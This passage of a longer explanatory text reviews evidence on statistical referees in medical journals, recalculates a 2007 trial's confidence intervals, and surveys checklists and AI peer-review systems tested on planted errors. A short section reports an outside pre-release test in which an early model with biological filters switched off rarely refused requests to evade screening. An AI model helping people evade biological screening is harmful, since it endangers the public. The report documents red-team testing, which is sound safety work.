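A trained reader with the right numbers could catch many of the errors described so far. One remedy is to appoint such a reader, as medical journals have done since at least the 1970s. Their statistical referees check a paper's design and statistics, and experts in its subject review it as well.

Medical journals had good reason to use statistical referees. Altman (1998), in *Statistical reviewing for medical journals*, collected 13 earlier reviews of the share of papers with acceptable statistics. That share ranged from 10% to 61%, and was about the same in the last review (30% in 1996) as in the first (28% in 1966). Altman advises against averaging the figures because the definition of an error varied between reviews.

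*Statistical reviewing for a medical journal* (Bennett, Leary and colleagues, 2026) describes how a referee reads the whole manuscript and decides whether its statistics are sound, can be repaired, or contain a flaw that makes the results unreliable. The referee then lists the major problems, followed by the minor ones. A problem is major if it has led to an unsafe conclusion. According to the paper, major problems are common in submitted manuscripts, but authors can nearly always repair them.

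### A trial at one Spanish journal

The best evidence on whether statistical referees help comes from *Medicina Clínica*, a weekly journal in Barcelona. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) randomly divided 129 manuscripts among four kinds of review. Every manuscript was due to go to two clinical reviewers who knew its subject. The first group had no further review, and the second also went to a statistical referee. For the third, the journal sent the clinical reviewers a letter suggesting a checklist of what a paper should report. The fourth had both the referee and the letter. This 2×2 design tests the referee and the letter at once, since about half of the manuscripts got each.

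The journal used 39 referees. Twenty-one had degrees in technical subjects, mainly statistics, and the other 18 had trained in medicine, biology or psychology.

Two raters scored each manuscript before and after review, without knowing which type of review it had received. They gave 1 to 5 points on each of 36 items, so the total could range from 36 to 180. Fourteen manuscripts dropped out after their authors missed a deadline (5 of the 60 with a statistical referee and 9 of the 69 without), which left 115.

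The average score rose by 9.1 and 11.3 points in the two groups with a statistical referee, and by 4.5 and 4.7 points in the two groups without one. Cobo and colleagues estimated the effect of the referee at 5.5 points and the effect of suggesting a checklist at 0.9.

The referee's effect was real but modest. A gain of 5.5 points is equivalent to one extra point on five or six of the 36 items. The manuscripts started at an average of 84.5, or 2.3 points per item, so most still needed a lot of improvement. Their starting scores had a standard deviation of 19.1, so a 5.5-point gain would lift an average manuscript above about 61% of the original submissions.

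#### Checking the trial's intervals

The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.3 to 6.7 for the referee's effect. A reader can check it, because the paper also gives the standard deviation of the changes (6.4 points) and the size of each group. With 55 manuscripts that had a referee and 60 that did not, the standard error of the difference is

6.4 × √(1/55 + 1/60) = 1.19 points

The interval should therefore extend 1.96 × 1.19, or about 2.3 points, either side of the estimate. The printed one extends only 1.2.

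| Measure | Effect, in points | Printed 95% interval | Recalculated 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a statistical referee | 5.5 | 4.3 to 6.7 | 3.2 to 7.8 |
| Suggesting a checklist | 0.9 | −0.3 to 2.1 | −1.4 to 3.2 |

Intervals as narrow as the printed ones would have required about 460 manuscripts. A secondary analysis in the paper estimated the referee's effect at 5.9 points, with an interval of 3.4 to 8.5. That interval is about as wide as it should be, so the mistake probably affects only the main results.

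The cause may be the way statistical software codes the groups. If it labels manuscripts without a referee −1 and those with one +1, the regression coefficient is half the difference between the groups, and its standard error is halved too. Doubling the coefficient but not the width of its interval would then give the printed figures. Printing one standard error either side of the estimate, instead of 1.96, would give almost the same result, so readers can't tell from the paper which happened. Nobody seems to have published a correction.

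The main finding still holds, since 5.5 points is more than four standard errors from zero. Cobo and colleagues write in their abstract that suggesting a checklist had no effect, but the recalculated interval includes a benefit of up to 3.2 points, more than half of what the referee added. The data do show that adding a referee helped more than suggesting a checklist, with a difference of 4.6 points and an interval of about 1.3 to 7.9.

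#### Which items improved

Cobo and colleagues also tested the referee's effect on each of the 36 items, and ten improved significantly. The largest gains were in quantitative methods (0.50 points), clear reporting (0.49), study design (0.41) and the reporting of multiple measures (0.38). The other six that improved were sample size, figures and tables, diagnostic tests, organisation, style, and an item on oversight or fabrication.

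The item on confidence intervals is not among the ten, although it started at only 1.9 out of 5. A gain may have been too small for the trial to detect, but the trial provides no evidence that referees get authors to add missing error bars.

With 36 tests at the 5% level, about two items would come out significant if the referee had no effect, so ten significant items is far more than chance would explain. If the items' intervals are correct, the gains in quantitative methods, clear reporting and study design would also remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 36 tests. With the checklist letter, two items improved significantly and two got significantly worse, which could easily be noise.

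#### The extra reviewer and the raters' guesses

Manuscripts with a statistical referee had one more reviewer than the others. An extra clinician might have helped as well, but the trial had no group to test this. The largest gains were in methods and design, which suggests that the referees' statistical expertise mattered. But organisation and style also improved, and any careful reader could have helped with those.

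The raters could sometimes tell which manuscripts had gone to a referee, perhaps because the revisions contained new statistics. They guessed correctly for 60.8% of the 79 manuscripts they made a guess about (interval 49.1% to 71.6%). If they scored those manuscripts more generously, the true effect is smaller. The secondary analysis accounted for their guesses and still found an effect of 5.9 points. The result would have been more convincing with independent raters, because one of the two was Erik Cobo, the paper's first author, and the raters could change their scores after hearing each other's reasons.

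### Other results from the same journal

The same journal had run a smaller trial a few years earlier. *Effect of statistical review on manuscript quality in Medicina Clínica (Barcelona)* (Arnau, Cobo and colleagues, 2003) compared clinical review with joint clinical and statistical review on 43 manuscripts. The estimated effect was 1.35, with an interval of −0.45 to 3.16, so it was not statistically significant. Some manuscripts in the clinical group had gone to a statistical expert anyway. An analysis that allowed for this gave an interval of 0.3 to 3.7, but it no longer compared the randomly assigned groups.

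*Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011) tested a more demanding kind of review on 92 manuscripts that had already passed ordinary peer review. Cobo, a senior statistician, compared each manuscript with the published guideline for its type of study and wrote specific requests, an average of 13.5 per manuscript. In one, he asked for a 95% confidence interval and suggested an exact method in case the sample was too small for the usual formula. The trial assigned 51 manuscripts to receive these requests and 41 to ordinary review alone, although four of the 41 received an additional review anyway.

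The main outcome, overall quality on a scale of 1 to 5, rose by 0.25 points more with the additional review, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.54. With the additional review, 43% of manuscripts improved at all, compared with 20% without it, a significant difference. However, the team had designed the trial around the average score, so the fairest reading is that the additional review probably improved quality slightly. The three junior statisticians who rated the manuscripts also correctly guessed a manuscript's group more often than chance, in 62% of cases.

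Authors also followed suggestions from the additional reviews less fully than those from the ordinary ones, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. One explanation is that some suggestions came too late to follow. The additional reviews asked about sample size in 92% of manuscripts, and an author who never planned a sample size can't supply the reasoning for it after the study is over.

#### Pooling the trials

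Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, searched for every randomised trial of ways to improve peer review in medicine. They found 22, of which only the 2003 and 2007 trials tested the effect of a statistical referee on its own. Combining the two, they estimated that a referee improves a manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.98. They left out manuscripts that also had a checklist, so the estimate rests on 105 manuscripts. The interval is about as wide as expected for that many manuscripts, so the error in the 2007 paper does not seem to have affected the combined estimate.

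They describe both trials in the text as having a low risk of bias, but in their table they rate the 2003 trial at high risk from missing data, because it randomised 82 manuscripts and analysed only 43. They also counted the 2011 trial as a test of checklists, although a statistician wrote all the additional reviews. Adding it to the other two trials would lower the estimate to roughly 0.5 standard deviations, with an interval of about 0.2 to 0.8.

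#### Citations

Raters can't influence how often other researchers cite a paper. In 2019, Vilaró, Cortés and colleagues counted the citations that the papers from the 2007 and 2011 trials had received by the end of 2016 (*Adherence to reporting guidelines increases the number of citations*).

| Trial and type of review | Papers | Average citations | Median citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, standard | 27 | 8.4 | 4 |
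| 2007, with statistical referee | 26 | 8.4 | 4.5 |
| 2007, with checklist | 22 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| 2007, with both | 24 | 10.7 | 6.5 |
| 2011, standard | 41 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 2011, with additional review | 51 | 5.1 | 3 |

Vilaró and colleagues estimated that using both a statistician and a checklist raised citations by 43% compared with standard review, with an interval of 3% to 98%. The 2011 trial has 86% of the weight in that estimate. The two groups in that trial had the same median number of citations, so the higher average comes mainly from a few frequently cited papers. In the 2007 trial, papers that had only the statistical referee averaged no more citations than papers with standard review.

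Vilaró and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not calculate a sample size for it. Citations also measure how much attention a paper gets, and a paper can get attention because it is wrong.

#### One team and one scale

All of this evidence comes from a single journal and from overlapping teams that always included Cobo. Referees at a more prestigious journal might be better, but its manuscripts might have less room for improvement. No randomised trial of statistical referees seems to have appeared since 2011.

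The quality scale used in all three trials measures how well a paper reports its research, not whether the research is correct, so a paper that clearly describes a wrong calculation can score well. For example, the 2007 paper reports its group sizes, standard deviation and confidence intervals, but the intervals are half as wide as they should be. The clear reporting did let readers find the mistake.

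### Training the ordinary reviewers

A cheaper idea is to train ordinary reviewers to find more errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. The team planted nine major errors in each of three test papers. Before any training, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper.

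At that rate, two reviewers who missed errors independently would together miss about half of them (0.71 × 0.71). In practice they would probably miss more, because the same errors tend to be hard for everyone to spot. The reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error, but fewer than 40% of those who did not reject the paper noticed it.

Some of the reviewers attended a workshop or worked through a self-taught course. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers*, a 2023 review of ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of the nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7, a difference of 0.55 (interval 0.20 to 0.90). According to ASAPbio, a group that works on improving peer review, the benefit was no longer apparent six months after the training.

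Ordinary readers can miss even more. NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report.

Nobody seems to have tested specialist statistical referees on planted errors like these. Such a test would measure how many mistakes a referee catches, which the Spanish trials could not do.

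### Checklists and who uses them

Asking reviewers to use a checklist does little by itself. Cochrane found two trials, covering 421 manuscripts in total, in which journals emailed reviewers a reminder to check the items on a reporting checklist. The share of items that authors reported adequately rose by 2 percentage points, with an interval of −2 to 6.

*Does peer review improve the statistical content of manuscripts* (Garcia-Costa, Forte and colleagues, 2022) studied 27,467 submissions to four Royal Society journals. Three of the journals had a question about statistics on their reviewer form, and the fourth did not. The question made no relevant difference to how much the statistical content of manuscripts changed during review. This is weak evidence despite the large sample, because only one journal lacked the question, and any other peculiarity of that journal could hide or mimic an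 effect. The study also counted statistical terms, such as "confidence interval", without checking whether they were used correctly.

Checklists work better when someone has the job of applying them. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. After a short online course, each checked one manuscript with COBPeer, a web tool that breaks a reporting guideline into specific questions. The tool covers eight parts of a report, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments, and has a ninth item for checking whether the main outcome matches the one registered in advance.

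Pairs of experienced reviewers provided the correct answers. On average, the junior researchers classified 6.39 of the nine parts correctly and the journals' usual reviewers 5.03, a difference of 1.36 (interval 0.88 to 1.84). The two groups also made different kinds of errors.

| | Junior researchers with COBPeer | Usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting that they flagged | 86% | 20% |
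| Adequate reporting that they flagged by mistake | 39% | 23% |
| Switched main outcomes that they flagged | 61% | 11% |
| Unswitched main outcomes that they flagged by mistake | 23% | 2% |

The usual reviewers queried adequate reporting about as often as incomplete reporting, so their comments gave an editor almost no information about which parts were incomplete. The junior researchers caught most of the gaps but also raised many false alarms, so an editor would need to check their list before sending it to the authors. The comparison is a little unfair to the usual reviewers, since nobody had asked them to check each part, and Chauvin and colleagues counted any part they didn't mention as approved. The study did not test whether the manuscripts improved.

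*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) tested this at *BMJ Open*. The journal requires a completed checklist with manuscripts reporting randomised trials. For 12 of 24 manuscripts, a doctoral student with expertise in the checklist compared the authors' entries for eight important items with the manuscript itself. The student then wrote precise requests for anything missing, and the editor sent these to the authors with the ordinary reviews.

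The revised manuscripts adequately reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items, compared with 5.68 in the control group. After adjustment for starting scores, the difference was 1.43 items (interval 0.31 to 2.58). That is about 18 percentage points, while an emailed reminder produced a difference of 2 points. One of the items with the largest differences requires an estimate of each effect and its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. The 2007 trial did not find this kind of improvement.

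The trial was small, and the journal rejected six of the 24 manuscripts before they could be revised. Blanco and colleagues gave these six an assumed final score, which was higher for worse manuscripts because they counted rejecting a poor manuscript as a success. In the most pessimistic scenario for the missing scores, the difference between the groups falls to 0.03 items, but that scenario is unlikely because it assumes that all three rejected manuscripts in the control group would have reached a perfect score. Among the revised manuscripts, six of the nine with the extra requests ended with a perfect score, compared with one of the nine without them, which had started with one. Cobo took part in this study too, as one of the two raters.

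### How many journals use referees, and what it costs

Hardwicke and Goodman (2020), in *How often do leading biomedical journals use statistical experts*, surveyed 364 leading journals in 2017 and got usable answers from 107. Of these, 25 (23%) sent every research article to a statistical reviewer, and 36 (34%) sent a tenth or fewer.

In a similar survey from 1998, 33% of 114 journals gave every article a statistical review. It is not clear that the share has changed since then, because the interval for the 10-point fall runs from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 2, if the two samples were independent. The true share among medical journals is probably much lower than 23%, because the later survey covered mainly prestigious journals and editors who care about statistics were probably more likely to reply.

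Of the journals that rarely used statistical review, 14 said their articles didn't need it, nine lacked the money or the reviewers, and eight thought their ordinary reviewers and editors handled the statistics well enough. The planted-error trial is a reason to doubt the last answer.

Among the 71 journals that used statistical review more often, about a quarter reported that it added no time to a decision, about a quarter less than a week, about a quarter one to two weeks, and about a quarter more than two weeks. Fifty-five per cent paid their statistical reviewers. Hardwicke and Goodman explain that payment is often necessary because statisticians are in demand and are reviewing outside their own field.

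The work takes an hour or two per manuscript. In the 2011 Spanish trial, the statistician took an average of 28 minutes to read a manuscript and 41 to draft the review. The student at *BMJ Open* took 87 minutes per manuscript for only eight items. Chauvin and colleagues asked their junior researchers to take no more than 30 minutes, but did not monitor the time.

The supply of referees may limit statistical review more than money does. Bennett and colleagues report a shortage of statistical reviewers and a lack of training for new ones. Their online workshop in January 2025 attracted 167 registrations, and about 70% of registrants had never written a statistical review.

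*Authors' Assessment of the Impact and Value of Statistical Review*, by Stack, Ludwig and colleagues, reports a survey of 489 authors whose papers appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* from 2012 to 2016. Of the 337 who replied, 58% said that responding to the statistical editors took considerable effort, and 57% saw a moderate or large improvement in their paper. The improvement was worth the effort for 54%, while 10% said it was not. Only 2% thought the review had made their paper worse. These figures are probably too favourable, because the survey left out authors whose papers the journal had rejected.

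In Hardwicke and Goodman's survey of editors, 73% of those who used statistical review said it led to an important change in at least half of the manuscripts. These editors had chosen to use statistical referees, so their impressions are weaker evidence than the trials.

### When statistical review fails

Statistical referees and ordinary reviewers can give authors conflicting advice. Day, Schriger and colleagues (2002), in *The use of dedicated methodology and statistical reviewers for peer review*, classified the comments in 193 reviews for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where one of two specialists checked the methods of every research article. The specialists' comments on methods often contradicted the ordinary reviewers' comments. The ordinary reviewers paid much less attention to methods, so an editor has a reason to side with the specialist, though the specialist may still be wrong.

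A referee can be mistaken. Hardwicke and Goodman point out that an editor with no staff statistician may not know whether a referee's request is reasonable, especially if the authors' statistician disagrees. Suppose a referee told the developer in the invented report to check whether the two models' separate error bars overlap. That would be bad advice because both models answered the same prompts, but an untrained editor might well pass it on. A referee who asks for unplanned analyses also adds comparisons that the authors must count.

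Nobody seems to have measured how often statistical referees are wrong. The junior researchers' false alarms show that a keen reviewer with a checklist can make many unnecessary requests. Bennett and colleagues advise referees to say when a method is outside their expertise, so the editor can get a second opinion. Putting a statistician on the editorial team also helps, and 56% of the journals that regularly used statistical review chose their reviewers from that team.

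Correct criticism improves a paper only if someone follows it up. Hardwicke and Goodman describe a study by Schriger and colleagues, which found that statistical review improved papers at a leading emergency medicine journal, but that many errors flagged by referees still appeared in print. Some authors said they had fixed a problem when they had not, and others ignored the comment or argued against it. Sometimes the journal never passed the comment on. No editor checked the final version against the referee's list.

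The journal later changed its procedures. The obvious safeguard is to show the referee the revised manuscript, and 72% of the journals that regularly used statistical review said they always or usually did so. This works because an editor can refuse to publish until the authors fix the problem, but nobody has that power over a developer that publishes its own safety report.

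## What checklists, software and AI reviewers catch in machine learning

Machine learning conferences send papers on safety evaluations to reviewers who know the subject, but don't usually appoint a statistical referee. The number of papers also makes careful checking difficult. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports that submissions to the ICLR conference grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, in which two independent committees disagreed on about 25% of papers.

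System cards don't go through peer review. The developer's own staff do most of the writing and checking, and outside evaluators sometimes test the model before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of one such test. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on October 26, and SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30 and a final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

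SecureBio found that an early version of the model, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all such requests. An outside test like this can reveal a dangerous fault within days, but it measures the model again rather than checking the statistics in the developer's own report.

### What the guidelines ask for

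NeurIPS requires authors to attach a checklist of 15 questions to each paper. The seventh is whether the paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined" or other appropriate information about statistical significance. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and give a reason. Because they are assessing their own work, the reliability of the answer depends on how well a reviewer checks it against the paper.

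Government bodies also offer statistical advice, which developers can ignore. Arawjo notes that under proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, testers should report confidence intervals and reduce errors from LLM judges. Such guidelines often don't specify which methods to use. Keller and colleagues describe methods in a NIST report, but only for yes-or-no results, and they warn that very small benchmarks limit what standard methods can do.

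The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, but companies that sign it report to the European Commission's AI Office. That office could ask a developer for a missing interval, so it is more like a journal editor than NIST or the Canadian institute is.

### Checks that need no judgement

Software can do some checks by arithmetic alone. It can calculate the Wilson interval of 3.5% to 10.2% from 12 compliant answers out of 200. It can also recalculate a paper's printed interval from a standard deviation and the group sizes, which would have exposed the faulty intervals in the 2007 Spanish trial of statistical referees.

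Software can also look for impossible percentages, such as 6.2% of 200 prompts. With 200 prompts, the rate can only be a multiple of 0.5%, so only 201 of the 1,001 percentages with one decimal place are possible. The test would catch about 80% of percentages typed at random. With 1,000 prompts, every percentage with one decimal place is possible and the test catches nothing. If a report rounds to whole percentages, the test stops working at 100 prompts.

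A script can also list every percentage with no sample size nearby. Someone has to check the list, because some of those sample sizes will be given at the top of the section.

Psychologists have used a program called statcheck for years. It finds statistical tests in a paper's text, recalculates each p-value from the other numbers printed with it, and flags any that differ from the reported value. Statcheck relies on psychology's standard format for reporting test results. It would have little to check in machine learning, where few benchmark papers report statistical tests.

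With item-level data, software can also choose the statistical method. Arawjo's Python package, evalstats, takes a spreadsheet with one row for each item and model. A single command returns 95% intervals, p-values corrected for multiple comparisons, and groups of models that are statistically tied. The package picks each method based on the type of score and the number of items, and corrects for the LLM judge's bias if the spreadsheet includes enough human grades. The evaluation framework Inspect does less, but it averages repeated answers to a prompt before calculating a standard error. When Arawjo was writing, two other industry tools, promptfoo and Weights & Biases Weave, gave no measure of uncertainty.

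Software's automatic choices are still open to dispute. Ortin's software uses a bootstrap interval for graded scores that are far from normally distributed, while Arawjo warns against the bootstrap for small tests. Two packages could therefore give different intervals for the same spreadsheet. Software also can't correct for anything the spreadsheet leaves out. If the developer in the invented report didn't record which prompts share a scenario, the program would treat all 200 as independent. It also couldn't account for the other seven checkpoints.

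### An AI assistant for the NeurIPS checklist

Checking whether a paper defines its error bars correctly requires reading the paper. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could do this for authors before they submitted to NeurIPS 2024. For each checklist question, GPT-4 received the paper, the author's answer and the reason for it, then wrote comments and marked the answer as fine or in need of improvement.

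Authors volunteered 234 submissions covering 184 different papers. Among the 63 authors who answered surveys before and after using the assistant, about 70% found it useful and about 70% planned to make changes. These are opinions from a self-selected group, and the experiment had no control group. In 52 responses that described problems, 20 authors complained that the assistant was inaccurate and 14 that it was too strict.

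The assistant's warnings did little to separate good papers from bad ones. It flagged at least 8 of the 15 answers for every author, and 12 or 13 for more than half of them. It was also inconsistent. When authors resubmitted a paper without changing a checklist answer or its justification, the assistant's verdict on that answer changed 19% of the time, although edits to the paper may explain some of this. The assistant processed only text extracted from the PDF, not figures, where many papers put their error bars.

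Three of the authors who resubmitted changed their answer on error bars from "no" to "yes". That doesn't prove their papers improved, because Goldberg and colleagues also showed that authors could get better marks by having a language model rewrite their justifications with invented details. An automated checker should therefore quote the interval from the paper, so a person can confirm in seconds that it exists.

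### AI feedback for reviewers

Thakkar and colleagues instead tested AI feedback for reviewers, in a randomised trial with 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025. They assigned about half the reviews to receive comments from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The comments were designed to help reviewers make vague criticisms specific, find parts of the paper that might answer their questions, and rephrase unprofessional remarks. Each review cost about 50 cents to process.

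Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The 26.6% excludes 3,521 reviews that were assigned to receive feedback but got none, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. If those are included, reviewers updated at least 22.4% of the reviews assigned to feedback, so the effect is at least 13 percentage points rather than 17, which is still large.

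Two researchers compared the old and new versions of 100 updated reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had picked reviews that adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the average update was probably a smaller improvement. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with feedback and 30.8% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

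The trial did not measure whether reviewers found more statistical errors. The system could have helped a reviewer turn "weak statistics" into a specific request for a confidence interval. But it was designed not to suggest new criticisms, so it would not have helped with a missing interval that no reviewer had noticed.

### Planting errors to test AI reviewers

Other systems review the paper themselves. Researchers measure how much these systems catch by planting errors in real papers and counting how many the system reports. Bianchi and colleagues did this with a checker based on GPT-5, and three teams have since tested newer models. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used papers from eight scientific fields. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used psychology papers, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues,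 2026) used astrophysics and machine learning papers.

| Test | Planted errors | Caught by the best single system | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90, in 5 AI papers | 60% | 53 of 316 flags (17%) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Four types, in 24 papers | 72% | No rate measured |
| Litvak | 100, in 10 psychology papers | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180, in 15 machine learning papers | 81% | 9 of 69 flags (13%) |

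The percentages aren't directly comparable, because each team planted different errors. They are also less precise than they look, because the errors are clustered within papers. Bianchi and colleagues' 90 errors came from only five papers, which members of the team had co-written. The models tested are at least several months old, so the newest ones would probably catch more errors.

Bianchi and colleagues also ran their checker on 2,500 published papers from three leading machine learning venues. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The team checked all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263. Over half of the mistakes flagged across all the papers were in mathematics or formulas. The checker had instructions to ignore experimental design, so it probably wouldn't have flagged a test with too few prompts.

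Nguyen and colleagues' results are more relevant to safety evaluations. Their best system caught 85% of the planted experimental errors, which included misinterpreted results and p-hacking (trying many analyses and reporting the one that works), but only 47% of small changes to formulas and numbers. In a separate comparison on 70 conference papers, human reviewers wrote 80% of the comments on novelty and other whole-paper questions, while AI systems wrote 68% of those on experiments. One AI system criticised a table for reporting results "without any measure of variability or significance tests", and a reviewer should make the same complaint about the invented report.

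#### Instructions and false alarms

Detailed instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. For the machine learning papers, Zubeldia and colleagues first prompted each model with a one-sentence request for a referee report, then with 978 lines of instructions on what to check.

| Model | One-sentence request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 72% |
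| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 51% |

The detailed instructions also got an AI agent to check numbers by running code. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Code wrote 21 multi-line Python scripts with the instructions and none with only the short request. With the instructions and its tools, it caught 91% of the numerical errors, while the same model without tools caught 79%. On the machine learning papers, the tools made no clear difference.

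Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by running the same systems on clean copies of the papers. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 raised 69 flags on the 15 machine learning papers, and nine were clearly false. With the short request, it raised 131 flags, and 12 were false. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable, with 67% of those on machine learning papers judged false. The team used software from its own AI reviewer, Skepthical, to help decide which mathematics flags were false, and this may have favoured Skepthical in the comparison.

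False positives are a common complaint in everyday use. When Nguyen and colleagues put their system online, users disliked 283 of its comments and liked 407. An LLM judge attributed 109 of the dislikes to false positives and 49 to trivial nitpicks. Users voted on only 2.5% of comments, so these counts don't give an error rate.

Combining several systems catches more errors but leaves more comments to read. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 planted errors and all the systems together caught 93. The best system made 512 comments on ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and about seven of those 51 matched planted errors. Nobody checked whether the rest were right, but some probably were, because the papers had unplanted errors too.

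### Noticing what is missing

In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the preregistration details and a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a careful reader would ask whether the authors had measured other things without reporting them, but none of the AI systems raised this.

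Missing confidence intervals and an undisclosed choice among checkpoints are also omissions. If the developer in the invented report had left "best of 8 checkpoints" out of the small print, nothing else in the report would have looked wrong, and an AI reviewer asked only to find errors in general could easily miss the omission.

A model can find an omission more easily if it is asked a specific question, such as what the 95% interval is for the difference between two compliance rates, because it doesn't have to work out everything the report should contain. The gains from detailed instructions suggest that this would help, although Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in the text and did not test omissions of this kind. The NeurIPS assistant asked specific questions and still found fault with nearly everything, but it used a much older model and couldn't see figures. Nobody seems to have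 measured how reliably current models spot missing intervals in safety reports.

Some facts, such as how many checkpoints were tested, are known only to the developer. Reviewers can't learn these by reading, so they have to ask every developer, whether or not the report looks suspicious.

### Judging the research itself

An evaluation may not be worth running even if its report has all the right intervals. To test whether models can judge the value of research, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed them pairs of proposals for AI safety studies and asked which was better. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals, and experienced safety researchers had scored them.

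The researchers often disagreed. Four of them scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Agreement was 53% before the discussion and 68% afterwards among judgements that the researchers felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

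The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, with an interval of about 10 points either way. That is clearly below the researchers' 77% but hard to tell apart from guessing. The standard error for a guessing model on 92 pairs is √(0.25/92), or 5.2 points, so the best of 20 guessing models would score about 60% on average, as with the best of several checkpoints. In a November rerun, Sarah Wang found that two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

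Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. If those 74 pairs are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues suggest that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one fits the question. One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

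Spotting a missing interval is easier than judging a research idea because anyone can look at the report and agree on whether the interval is there. Similarly, readers in Bean and colleagues' review agreed far more often on whether a benchmark was publicly available than on how closely its tasks resembled real use. A developer can also easily test whether an AI reviewer spots missing intervals by deleting some from finished reports. Testing its judgement of research ideas would require experts, and even they would often disagree about the right answer.

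Models do much better on research decisions when they can see the results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight fixed problems in AI research and let them design one experiment after another, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Sherburn measured how much computing each model needed to match the best human expert's score on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Each experiment returned a result that the model could learn from, but a reviewer deciding whether 200 invented prompts resemble the requests users will make has no such result.

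## Choosing which checks to run first on a limited budget

Some of the checks described so far take minutes and others take weeks. A claim such as "40% safer" fails if any one check overturns it, meaning that the evidence no longer supports the claim. A reviewer can therefore stop at the first failure and save the cost of the remaining checks. The best check to run first is the one with the highest value of

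(chance that the error is present × chance that the check finds it × chance that the finding changes the conclusion) / cost

The three chances multiply to give q, the probability that the check overturns the claim. Suppose one check costs $25 and has a 30% chance of overturning the claim, while another costs $100 and has a 16% chance. A reviewer who starts with the $25 check needs the other one only 70% of the time, so the average cost is 25 + 0.70 × 100, or $95. The opposite order costs 100 + 0.84 × 25, or $121. In general, if the checks cost c₁ and c₂, running check 1 first is cheaper when

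c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂ < c₂ + (1 − q₂)c₁

This simplifies to c₁/q₁ < c₂/q₂, so the reviewer should sort the checks by c/q, the cost per claim overturned, and start with the lowest. According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), Mitten and Boothroyd in 1960 and Kadane in 1969 found this rule independently.

The rule assumes that the checks fail independently, but a report with too few items will tend to fail several at once. Finding the best order for dependent tests is NP-complete (Ünlüyurt, 2025, *Sequential testing problem*), so no known method is fast when there are many tests. A computer could compare all 720 possible orders of six checks, but it would need to know how strongly the failures are correlated, and nobody knows that.

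The rule also assumes that the cost of each check doesn't depend on which others are run. *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs* (2025) studies tests that cost less together than separately. In a safety evaluation, the same export of the answers can be used for pairing, clustering and human grading, so a reviewer who has exported the answers for one check should reconsider the order of the rest.

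### What the reviewer needs for each check

The table applies the checks to the invented report, starting with those that need the least from the developer.

| What the reviewer needs | What the checks expose in the invented report | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| The printed report | "40% safer" has no interval, 200 prompts are too few for a 4-point gap, and 20 categories give many chances of a false positive | 30 minutes, $25 |
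| Item-level data | The improvement is borderline after pairing and disappears if wordings of the same scenario tend to agree | 2 hours, $100 |
| A history of what the developer tried | The new model is the best of 8 checkpoints, so part of its lead may be luck | 1 hour, $50 |
| New human labels | The judge's errors could account for the whole gap | 3 hours 20 minutes, $170 |
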